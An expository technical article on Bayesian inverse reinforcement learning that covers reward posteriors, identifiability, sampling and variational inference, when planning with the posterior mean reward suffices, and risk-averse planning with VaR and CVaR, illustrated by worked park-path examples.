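# Carrying uncertainty from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning into decisions

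## What does Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning give a decision-maker?

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a family of statistical methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. Each method takes a record of behaviour, such as a driver's route or a doctor's treatment choices, and returns a probability distribution over the goals that could explain it. Machine learning researchers use these methods mainly to train robots and software on human examples, in tasks whose goals nobody can write down well.

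In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it. Stuart Russell posed the question for machine learning in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) formulated the problem probabilistically in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that a typical record of behaviour holds too little information to identify one goal, so the answer should be a distribution over goals. A distribution is harder to act on than a single goal, because it often leaves several plausible goals that call for different actions.

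### Policies, occupancy and return

These methods describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions over time when outcomes are partly random. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after an action), a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each state and action. The agent tries to maximise the long-run total of these rewards, with a reward t steps from now multiplied by γ^t. A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing an action in each state. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards it collects under a given reward function.

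Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write the return in a form that suits an uncertain reward. They count how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, in expectation, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t. This count is the policy's occupancy, u(s, a). The return is the occupancy multiplied by the reward and summed:

return = Σ u(s, a) × R(s, a), over all states s and actions a

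Suppose someone walks through a park every morning and can either cut across the grass, for a reward of +2, or take a detour, for a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9, a walker who always crosses has a crossing occupancy of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and a return of 20. A walker who tosses a coin each morning has an occupancy of 5 on each route and a return of 5 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 5. If the reward for crossing is really −4, the same occupancies give returns of −40 and −25. Occupancy depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so a planner can compute it once for each policy and use it to calculate the return under every reward function that is still plausible.

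Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest return. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir favour inferring the reward over copying the demonstrator's actions because a reward function is usually a more compact and portable description of a task. An agent that has the reward, unlike one that has only the old actions, can work out a new policy when the environment changes.

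### From demonstrations to a posterior

To reason backwards from actions to rewards, one needs a model of how rewards produce actions. The model runs through the optimal action value Q(s, a; R), which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, when the reward function is R. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator pursues one reward function with one unchanging policy, and that the demonstrator takes better actions more often without being infallible. In the form that is now standard, the probability of an action is

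P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; R))

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in state s. A demonstrator who behaves this way is Boltzmann-rational. The number beta (β) measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action: at 0 the choice is random, and as beta grows without limit the behaviour becomes optimal. Most work in the field takes beta as known, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out about their own method and its predecessors.

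Because the policy does not change over time, the probabilities of the separate actions multiply. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, which is the probability distribution over reward functions after one has taken the demonstrations D into account:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R), over all pairs (s, a) in D

The factor P(R) is the prior, the distribution over rewards that one held before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when one knows nothing about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior when a few goal states have high rewards and the rest low ones.

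The park path example shows the calculation. Suppose crossing the grass is worth +2 (a welcome shortcut), 0 (a matter of indifference) or −4 (a newly seeded lawn), with each value equally likely beforehand. The detour is known to be worth −1, beta is 1, and the demonstrator makes one trip and crosses the grass. Because the trip is one step long, the action values equal the rewards. If crossing is worth +2, the probability of crossing is e^2 / (e^2 + e^−1), or about 0.953.

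| Worth of the path | Prior | Probability of crossing | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1/3 | 0.953 | 0.550 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.731 | 0.422 |
| −4 | 1/3 | 0.047 | 0.027 |

The posterior column is the third column divided by its sum, 1.731, because the equal priors cancel. One crossing cut the probability of −4 from a third to under 3 per cent, but changed the relative probabilities of +2 and 0 much less.

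The denominator in the choice model, a sum over actions, affects the inference because it differs from one candidate reward to the next. Ramachandran and Amir left it as an unspecified normalising constant, while later papers, such as *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), write out the sum. Treating it as a constant would give 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002 for the park path, and the inference would no longer depend on the worth of the detour.

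Many users of such a distribution replace it with a point estimate, a single reward function. The posterior mean is the average reward function, here 0.550 × 2 + 0.422 × 0 − 0.027 × 4 ≈ 0.99 for the path. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the most probable reward function, here +2. The two differ by a factor of two after one observation, and neither shows how bad the path might be. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean, arguing that posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks, so the tallest one represents the rest poorly.

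### Uncertainty that data removes, and uncertainty that it does not

Some of the uncertainty about the grass comes from having too little evidence. Ten crossings in ten trips would raise the probability of +2 to 0.93 and lower that of −4 to less than one in a trillion. One crossing followed by one detour would make 0 the most probable value, at 0.69, with +2 and −4 at 0.16 each. With enough trips, we can identify which of the three values is correct.

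That result depends on the demonstrator's mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational walker crosses 95 per cent of the time if the path is worth +2 and 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 0, so the frequency of slips is evidence of how much better the path is. A flawless walker would always cross in both cases. The posterior would be one half for +2 and one half for 0 after the first crossing, and would be the same after a thousand.

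Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, and observing more behaviour of the same kind does not show which is correct. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme example of a reward function that is the same everywhere, under which every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Ramachandran and Amir give a small, less artificial example in which a demonstrator keeps returning to a state that leads at random back to itself or to one of two other states. A high reward in any of the three states would explain this behaviour.

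A demonstrator's slips reduce the ambiguity about its reward function but don't remove it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, one who maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, and assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that any assignment of long-run values to the states is compatible with the observed policy, and that exactly one reward function yields both.

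The park example has one state and two actions, so the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two routes' rewards. Assuming that the detour is worth exactly −1 lets that difference determine the path's reward. Without that assumption, different pairs of rewards would fit the choices equally well. For example, a path worth +2 and a detour worth −1 give a 95.3 per cent chance of crossing, and so do a path worth −1 and a detour worth −4. Uncertainty about beta would add a similar ambiguity, because doubling every reward while halving beta leaves every choice probability unchanged.

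Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves undetermined about the reward when the reward may also depend on the next state. Two kinds of change to the reward leave the policy the same. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any route these additions cancel except for the term at the start, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. The other change, S′-redistribution, shifts reward among the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the action's average reward fixed.

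Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on how the rewards are used. If all the reward functions that fit the data recommend the same policy, the decision-maker doesn't need to know which is true. Skalse and colleagues show that this holds for most kinds of data as long as the agent acts optimally in the environment where the data arose. It stops holding when the options change. Suppose the walker can now also stay at home, for a reward of 0. Crossing is still the best choice under (+2, −1), but staying at home is best under (−1, −4), and no number of old walks could have distinguished the two reward functions. For rewards that depend on the next state, Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that the learned rewards can be practically anything wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from those of the old.

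Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to an added constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats that constant as harmless because adding it to a reward function over states doesn't change the optimal policies in any task.

A Bayesian method does not remove the ambiguity. If two reward functions explain the demonstrations equally well, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, however many demonstrations there are. The decision-maker therefore receives a posterior that summarizes the evidence but keeps the prior's relative weights on any reward functions the demonstrations can't distinguish.

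### How the posterior is computed

One can do the sum by hand for three candidate rewards, but there is no closed formula when every state of a realistic task has its own reward, so the methods use sampling or approximation.

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It moves through the space of reward functions so that, in the long run, it spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. The reward functions lie on a fine grid. At each step the algorithm picks a neighbouring reward function at random and checks whether the current policy is still optimal under it. If not, it updates the policy with a few rounds of planning. It then compares the posterior densities at the new and old points. If the new density is higher, it moves; otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old.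 Because it uses only this ratio, it doesn't have to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1. For a uniform prior over a suitably small range of rewards, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number of steps required grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

The planning inside the loop is the expensive part. Chan and van der Schaar point out that where planning means training a deep neural network, one evaluation can take hours, and the sampler needs thousands. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by reversing the calculation. To go from rewards to optimal action values one has to solve the whole planning problem, but the way back is a subtraction:

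R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

The ValueWalk algorithm samples action values and computes the corresponding reward for each sample. This calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses the gradient of the density to reach distant but still plausible points.

Variational methods approximate the posterior instead of sampling from it exactly. They choose a convenient family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and adjust its parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. AVRIL, the method of Chan and van der Schaar, trains two neural networks together. One takes a state and outputs a mean and a variance for its reward, the other estimates action values, and a penalty keeps the two consistent. AVRIL has no planning loop and needs only the recorded demonstrations, which matters in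 medicine, where nobody can try out half-trained policies on patients. However, it keeps a single estimate of the action values, which makes its stated uncertainty about rewards too small.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) presents QVIRL, which applies the variational approach to action values. A network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action value, together with an embedding from which the method computes how the values vary together. These covariances are essential because adding the same amount to every action value in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data can determine the difference between two action values precisely while leaving their level uncertain. QVIRL then converts the Gaussian over action values into means and variances for the rewards, approximating the step that takes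 the best action. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues describe it as the first Bayesian method of this kind to train from raw pixels.

The planner receives the posterior in one of two forms. Sampling methods produce a list of N posterior samples, each a complete reward function with weight 1/N. A thousand samples for the park path would contain about 550 with +2, 422 with 0 and 27 with −4. Short lists are risky because twenty independent samples would miss the −4 more than half the time. Bajgar and colleagues drew 5,000 samples with ValueWalk to get a reference posterior for their tests of QVIRL on small grid-shaped environments.

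Variational methods give a mean with variances and, in QVIRL's case, covariances. This summary is compact, but reading it as a Gaussian imposes a shape that the posterior may not have. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the park posterior (0.99 and 1.66) gives a 6 per cent chance that crossing is worse than the detour, about twice the true figure, yet only about one chance in twenty thousand of a reward of −4 or lower. The Gaussian can replace the posterior for a planner that uses only the average reward, but not for one that must also account for the risk of very low rewards.

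### Three things to do with it

The simplest way to use the posterior is to choose the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the posterior mean finds this policy. In the park, the mean of 0.99 is well above −1, so a planner that averages crosses.

A planner can also guard against the bad cases. Crossing has a 2.7 per cent chance of ending up 3 points worse than the detour, and whether that risk is tolerable depends on what the points stand for. Brown and colleagues compare a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Both are uncertain about the reward, but the car should slow down or change lanes because a mistake could kill someone, while the robot may as well keep cleaning.

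The last option is to postpone all or part of the decision and gather more evidence. Demonstrations take human time, so it helps to request the most useful ones, and Bajgar, Gould and colleagues study how to choose the starting state for the next demonstration. Which demonstrations are useful depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to learn the reward itself, perhaps to understand drivers' preferences, would want to know whether the path is worth +2 or 0. That difference doesn't matter for choosing a route, because crossing is better than the detour either way. When the goal is to choose well, Bajgar and colleagues aim for a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its regret is below a tolerance ε. Regret is how much less the policy earns than the best policy under the same reward function.

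In the park example, with a tolerance of 1, crossing has no regret if the path is worth +2 or 0, and a regret of 3 if it is worth −4. Crossing therefore meets the standard at δ = 0.05 but not at δ = 0.01. Under the posterior, the demonstrator has an 83 per cent chance of crossing again on a second trip. A second crossing would lower the probability of −4 to 0.16 per cent, and the policy would then also meet the standard at δ = 0.01. A detour would raise that probability to 16 per cent, and the policy would then fail at δ = 0.05 as well.

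## When is it enough to plan with the average reward?

Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the only goal is to maximize expected return, a planner can use the posterior mean reward and discard the rest of the posterior. This saves a great deal of work, because any ordinary planning algorithm can handle a single reward function. However, the result gives no such guarantee for the MAP estimate and applies only to some objectives, and one part of the theorem as they state it is false.

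### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the posterior contains the reward functions R_1 to R_N with probabilities p_1 to p_N, and take any policy with occupancy u. The expected return of the policy is its return under each candidate, weighted by that candidate's probability:

Σ_i p_i × [Σ u(s, a) × R_i(s, a)] = Σ u(s, a) × [Σ_i p_i × R_i(s, a)] = Σ u(s, a) × R̄(s, a)

Here R̄ is the posterior mean reward, and the sums without an index run over all states and actions. The first equality only changes the order of the sums, which we can do because the occupancy is the same under every candidate reward. The left-hand side is the expected return over the posterior, and the right-hand side is the return under R̄. They are equal for every policy, so a policy that maximises one maximises the other.

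In the park, a walker who always crosses gets a return of 20, 0 or −40, depending on the true reward function. These returns average about 9.9 over the posterior. Multiplying the walker's occupancy of 10 by the mean reward of 0.99 gives the same result.

Ramachandran and Amir prove the result separately for every starting state. They write the returns of a policy from all the states as a list V, the rewards of the states as a list R, and the policy's transition probabilities as a matrix T. The return from a state is its reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so V = R + γTV, and therefore

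V = (I − γT)^−1 R

where I is the identity matrix. Each row of the inverse matrix holds the expected discounted visits to every state from one starting point, so each return is again a weighted sum of rewards. A Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state at once. The optimal policy for the posterior mean therefore has the highest expected return wherever the agent starts.

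The best policy for the mean reward also has the lowest expected regret. Expected regret is the average, over the posterior, of what the best policy for each reward would earn, minus the chosen policy's expected return. The first term is the same whichever policy the planner chooses, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected return. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the theorem in this form for a learner that faces several environments. Planning with the same mean reward minimises expected regret in each one, but the learner has to plan again each time because the best policy for that reward changes with the environment.

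Planning with the average reward is also enough when the policy is constrained, as long as the constraints don't depend on the unknown reward. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider an agent that must transfer demonstrated behaviour to a new environment while keeping a known cost within a budget. They minimise average regret over a bounded set of rewards that explain the demonstrations, and do so by planning with the centre of that set.

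Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove that the theorem also holds for infinite state spaces if returns are bounded. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because a posterior may not have a mean. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the average diverges under a prior that is flat over all real numbers, because the set of rewards that explain a given behaviour is unbounded. Ramachandran and Amir suggest trying this prior when one doesn't want to set a maximum reward.

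Schwarzer and colleagues apply the theorem by learning the mean directly. They train a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known, and penalise squared error. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the method leads to policies that maximise expected return. It doesn't require an explicit model of the demonstrator, but the training examples must come from the same kind of behaviour that the system will meet later. The method scored close to the maximum on an existing benchmark for inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour. It doesn't estimate the spread of the posterior, so a planner that needs this must get it elsewhere.

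### What the average leaves unsolved

Planning with the posterior mean reward does as well in expectation as the best use of the full posterior, but uncertainty still lowers the expected reward compared with knowing the true reward function. Suppose crossing the grass is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, while the detour is worth −1 for certain. Crossing is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 on average, so the planner takes the detour.

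| Route | Return if crossing is worth +1 | Return if crossing is worth −5 | Expected return | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1 | −5 | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| Detour | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |

The detour still has an expected regret of 1.2, because crossing would have been 2 points better in 60 per cent of cases. No other choice based on the same posterior has a lower expected regret.

The theorem applies to the exact mean, but planners usually estimate it from posterior samples. In this example, the planner wrongly crosses if more than two thirds of its samples have the value +1. This happens a quarter of the time with 20 independent samples, and roughly once in a hundred thousand attempts with 1,000.

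The mean also depends on what the prior assumed about rewards that the demonstrations can't distinguish. Take the two indistinguishable pairs of rewards for path and detour from the previous section, (+2, −1) and (−1, −4), and add a third option, staying at home, worth 0. Taking the path has the highest mean reward if the prior gives the first pair more than a third of the probability, and staying at home does if it gives less. No prior is obviously neutral. Lazzati and Metelli show that the common uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal, even before any demonstrations. They propose priors that treat the possible policies evenly, and derive formulas for the average rewards under them.

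### Why the MAP estimate has no such guarantee

In the table above, the MAP estimate is +1, which has probability 0.6. A planner that treats this estimate as the true reward crosses the grass and has an expected return of −1.4, when it could have had −1. If the bad case were −500, the mean would fall to −199.4, but the MAP estimate would still be +1 because it ignores how bad the less probable rewards are.

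Planning with the MAP estimate does no harm when all the plausible rewards have the same optimal policy, or when one of them has nearly all the probability. But the proof above applies only to the mean, and no comparable result holds for the MAP estimate.

This also affects work that doesn't mention posteriors. Ramachandran and Amir show that one of Ng and Russell's original algorithms returns the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior, if the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove similar results for five other methods, including maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the least committed distribution over behaviour that matches the demonstrations. People who use these methods are therefore planning with the peak of a posterior.

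In Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 experiments, policies planned with the posterior mean reward had substantially lower regret than policies from Ng and Russell's algorithm. The experiments used randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator: a learner that stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and a planner that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The two methods also differed in their priors and in how they treated mistakes, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from using the mean.

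### Choi and Kim's case for the MAP estimate

Choi and Kim take the opposite view. They argue that the posterior mean can lead to a policy inconsistent with the demonstrations, because it averages over the entire space of rewards, including infinitely many that don't fit the demonstrations. They consider the MAP estimate, which is a single point, more robust.

They illustrate this with five states in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other always sends it back to state 1. The true rewards are 0.1 in state 1, 1 in state 5 and 0 in between, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy, which the demonstrator follows in every state, is to try to move right. The learner knows that the three middle rewards are 0 and infers the other two, which must lie between 0 and 1. Its prior for each is a bell curve centred on the true value.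 Planning with the MAP estimate gives the demonstrated policy, but planning with the posterior mean gives a policy that keeps the agent in state 1 once it gets there. Under a uniform prior, the posterior-mean policy also sends the agent back to state 1 from state 2.

Choi and Kim measure agreement with the demonstrator, not expected return. They show that the rewards under which a given policy is optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Any average of such rewards satisfies them too, so if the posterior put all its weight on rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal, that policy would also be optimal for the mean. The mean can depart from the demonstrations only if the posterior allows for mistakes by the demonstrator, as it always does under the Boltzmann-rational model.

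Departing from the demonstrations can then be the better choice. Suppose an agent that tries to step off either end of the row stays where it is. Moving right is then optimal everywhere only if the reward in state 5 is at least 3.9 times the reward in state 1, which has a probability of just 13 per cent under a uniform prior. Suppose also that the posterior has only two candidates: the true rewards with probability 0.6, and a reward of 0.5 at both ends with probability 0.4. Starting from state 1, the demonstrated policy has a return of 2.14 under the first candidate and 2.31 under the second, or 2.21 on average. Staying in state 1 has a return of 1 under the first and 5 under the second, or 2.6 on average. Planning with the MAP estimate therefore gives the demonstrated policy, while planning with the mean reward gives staying. Staying is a mistake if the first candidate is correct, but the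 planner has no way to know that when it chooses.

The example's prior also favours the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim describe the prior mean as equal to the true reward, which is correct for the complete bell curves. Cutting the curves off at 0 and 1 leaves their peaks at the true values of 0.1 and 1 but moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54, so only the MAP estimate starts from the right answer. Under the uniform prior this advantage disappears, but the MAP estimate is then the reward function that makes the demonstrated actions most probable, so a test of agreement with those actions suits it particularly well. Comparing the two estimates on expected return would require drawing many true rewards from the prior, generating demonstrations for each and averaging the results.

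Their larger experiments do measure regret, in grid environments with 576 and 1,024 states. They report results for both estimates in four settings. With the Gaussian prior from which they had drawn the true rewards, the MAP estimate had lower regret in all four. The difference was large in one setting (0.16 against 2.21) and between 0.09 and 0.13 in the others. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate had lower regret in three settings but much higher regret in the fourth (1.63 against 0.35).

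If the model of the demonstrator and the prior are both correct, an exactly computed mean cannot have higher regret than the MAP estimate on average. The results must therefore come from a failure of these conditions or from chance. The learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, but the actual one was optimal. The mean may also have been computed inexactly, because its sampler took far longer to converge than the search for the MAP estimate. Each result averages only ten sets of demonstrations, so the small differences could be due to chance.

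In a simulated car race, Choi and Kim again judged the policies largely by how closely they resembled the demonstrator. A fast driver needed 20.4 steps on average to reach the goal. The MAP policy needed 24.8 and the mean policy 33.0, because the mean gave too much weight to speed itself. The true reward was again almost exactly at the peak of the prior. For a slow driver, both estimates recovered the demonstrated policy.

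The remaining argument from 2011 for the MAP estimate is mostly computational. Choi and Kim could find it in problems with 576 and 1,024 unknown weights, for which they report no posterior mean. That advantage has since shrunk because the ValueWalk sampler avoids the computationally intensive planning step, and the supervised method of Schwarzer and colleagues estimates the mean without sampling.

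### Regret across several starting states

Ramachandran and Amir claim more than the proof above shows. They list a policy's regrets from all the starting states and measure the size of the list with a p-norm, which raises each regret to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the regrets, and as p grows, it approaches the largest regret. They state that the optimal policy for the posterior mean minimises the expected norm for every p.

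They prove that this policy minimises the expected regret in each state. It therefore also minimises the expected sum of regrets across states, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The same is true of a weighted sum, such as an average over a known distribution of starting states, which is how most later work defines return. They only assert the result for the other norms, and a small example shows that it is false for them.

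Suppose rewards A and B are equally likely, and the task ends after one action. In state 1, action a has a regret of 0 under A and 1 under B, while action b has 0.9 under A and 0 under B. Their expected regrets are 0.5 and 0.45, so planning with the mean reward selects b. In state 2, action a′ has a regret of 0 under A and 1 under B, while b′ has 2 under A and 0 under B. Their expected regrets are 0.5 and 1, so planning with the mean reward selects a′.

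| Policy | Regrets under A (states 1, 2) | Regrets under B (states 1, 2) | Expected sum | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a′ (optimal for the mean) | 0.9, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| a, a′ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The policy (a, a′) has a slightly higher expected sum of regrets than the mean-reward policy, but its expected maximum is 0.50, little more than half as large. It has no regret under A, and both of its regrets occur under B, where the maximum includes only one of them. The mean reward doesn't show which regrets occur together, so a planner that has kept only the mean can't find this policy.

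In this example the claim fails for every p above about 1.08, not just for the maximum. For the ordinary Euclidean length, p = 2, the expected values are 0.95 for the mean-reward policy and 0.71 for (a, a′).

Whether this matters depends on how one scores a policy. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments and *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* both add up the regrets, so the theorem covers them. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses the largest regret across states to define how close a policy is to optimal. Minimising the expected value of that largest regret would require the full posterior. The mean-reward policy minimises the expected regret in every state at once, so it also minimises the largest expected regret, but not necessarily the expected largest regret.

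### The conditions

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward function for each of several training environments, inferred a posterior from these functions, and had robots plan with its mean. In new environments, regret was 69.8 per cent lower on average than with a single reward function tuned for all the training environments together. The comparison changed both how people specified the reward and how the robot planned, so it doesn't test the mean against other uses of a posterior. Ratner and colleagues call their planning method simple but note that it "disregards reward uncertainty". Planning with the mean loses no expected return under the conditions below. The park example, where crossing is worth +1 or −5, shows what can happen when those conditions don't hold.

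- The transition probabilities are known. Return multiplies occupancy by reward, and if both are uncertain and vary together, the average of the products differs from the product of the averages. Suppose a gardener locks the gate to the grass whenever crossing would be worth −5, so that anyone who tries ends up on the detour. Trying to cross is then worth 0.2 on average. A planner that combines the mean reward of −1.4 with a 60 per cent chance of an open gate expects −1.24 and takes the detour.

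- The agent cannot learn more about the reward before it finishes acting. If it can, its later actions may depend on which reward is true, and the occupancy is no longer the same under every candidate. A walker who discovers the worth of the path by crossing once, and then keeps to the better route every morning, has an expected return of 0.4 with γ = 0.9, against −10 for always taking the detour. Bajgar and colleagues choose the current policy by planning with the mean, but they use the spread of the posterior to decide which demonstration to request next.

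- The agent gets one attempt, and that attempt counts. When someone draws several actions from a policy and keeps the best, variety has a value that the mean reward doesn't capture. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for equally likely rewards that each favour a different action, paying 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. The best policy then divides its probability equally among the favoured actions. With two rewards and two draws, it succeeds 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a policy that always takes the same action, although both have the same expected reward on a single draw.

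- All the candidate rewards use a common, fixed unit. Boutilier (2003) showed that decisions based on averaged utility functions are sensitive to how one represents each function: dividing both of the rewards in the −5 case by four leaves the preferred route in that case unchanged, but makes crossing the better choice on average.

- The rewards belong to one person. If they belong to several people, the spread is a disagreement rather than a doubt, and averaging lets one person's gain make up for another's certain loss.

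- The decision-maker is risk-neutral, so that a gain of one point in one case exactly offsets a loss of one point in another equally likely case. A planner that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, for instance by maximising CVaR, the average return over the worst part of the posterior, has to know how far the returns spread below their mean.

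## How can a planner limit losses under the less favourable rewards?

In the original park example, a planner that averages over the posterior crosses the grass and accepts a 2.7 per cent chance that the lawn is newly seeded, which would make crossing worth −4. A more cautious planner would give up some expected return to do better in that case. Brown and colleagues turn this trade-off into a planning method called BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning). Its user must first decide which kind of risk to guard against and how to measure it.

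### Two kinds of risk

A policy can do badly because of chance events in the world (aleatoric risk) or because the planner was wrong about the reward function (epistemic risk). A walker faces aleatoric risk in a park where the value of crossing changes at random each morning, and the walker knows that it is +2 on 55 per cent of mornings, 0 on 42 per cent and −4 on 3 per cent. The risk is epistemic if the value is the same every morning but the walker doesn't know which of the three is correct, and gives them probabilities of 55, 42 and 3 per cent.

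With γ = 0.9, someone who always crosses can expect a discounted total of 9.9 in either park. In the first, good and bad mornings partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of about 3. In the second, every morning turns out the same way, so the total is 20, 0 or −40, with a standard deviation of about 13.

BROIL guards only against the second kind of risk. A return is already an average over chance events, so in the first park always crossing has a single known return of 9.9, and BROIL treats it as free of risk. Research on planning under the first kind of risk is much older, and *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) traces it to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. Some of the methods learn from cautious demonstrators and copy their attitude to chance, but Brown and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt them to doubts about the reward. One difficulty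 is that demonstrators presumably know their own goals, so their behaviour can't show how much caution those doubts call for.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Let X be the return of a policy under a reward function drawn from the posterior. A cautious planner looks at the worst part of the distribution of X, or tail, and must choose how large that tail is. The tail's size is usually written 1 − α, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5 per cent.

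Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the tail:

VaR_α[X] = the largest x for which P(X ≥ x) ≥ α

CVaR is the average return inside the tail. For a single crossing and a 5 per cent tail, the VaR is 0, because a return of at least 0 has a probability of 97 per cent and a return above 0 only 55 per cent. The worst 5 per cent of the posterior consists of the 2.74 per cent at −4 and another 2.26 per cent at 0, so

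CVaR = (0.0274 × (−4) + 0.0226 × 0) / 0.05 ≈ −2.19

VaR doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes in the tail are. If the seeded lawn were worth −400 with the same probability, the VaR of crossing would still be 0, but the CVaR would fall to about −219. Brown and colleagues give this as one reason not to plan with VaR when rare outcomes could be catastrophic.

### Bounding the regret of a given policy

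VaR is still useful for checking a policy that someone has already chosen. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to put an upper limit on the policy's regret. Regret is a loss, so here the bad tail is at the top of the distribution. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, find the best policy and subtract the return of the policy under test. This gives N regrets.
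3. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th regret, where k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

The number z sets the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. Without the last two terms, k would give the position of the sample at the α point. The formula moves 1.645 standard deviations further up the list because the number of samples that fall below the true VaR varies by chance, with a mean of Nα and a standard deviation of √(Nα(1 − α)). With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the method reports the 961st regret instead of the 950th.

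With 20 samples, the formula selects the 21st regret, but there are only 20. Even the largest of 20 independent regrets from a continuous distribution has only a 64 per cent chance of reaching that distribution's 95th percentile. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes at least 59 samples.

In the park, the lawn would be newly seeded in about 27 of a thousand samples. Crossing has a regret of 3 in those samples and 0 in the other 973. The bound is therefore 0 for α = 0.95 and 3 for α = 0.98, where k is 987. Someone who saw only the bound for α = 0.95 might conclude that crossing is safe.

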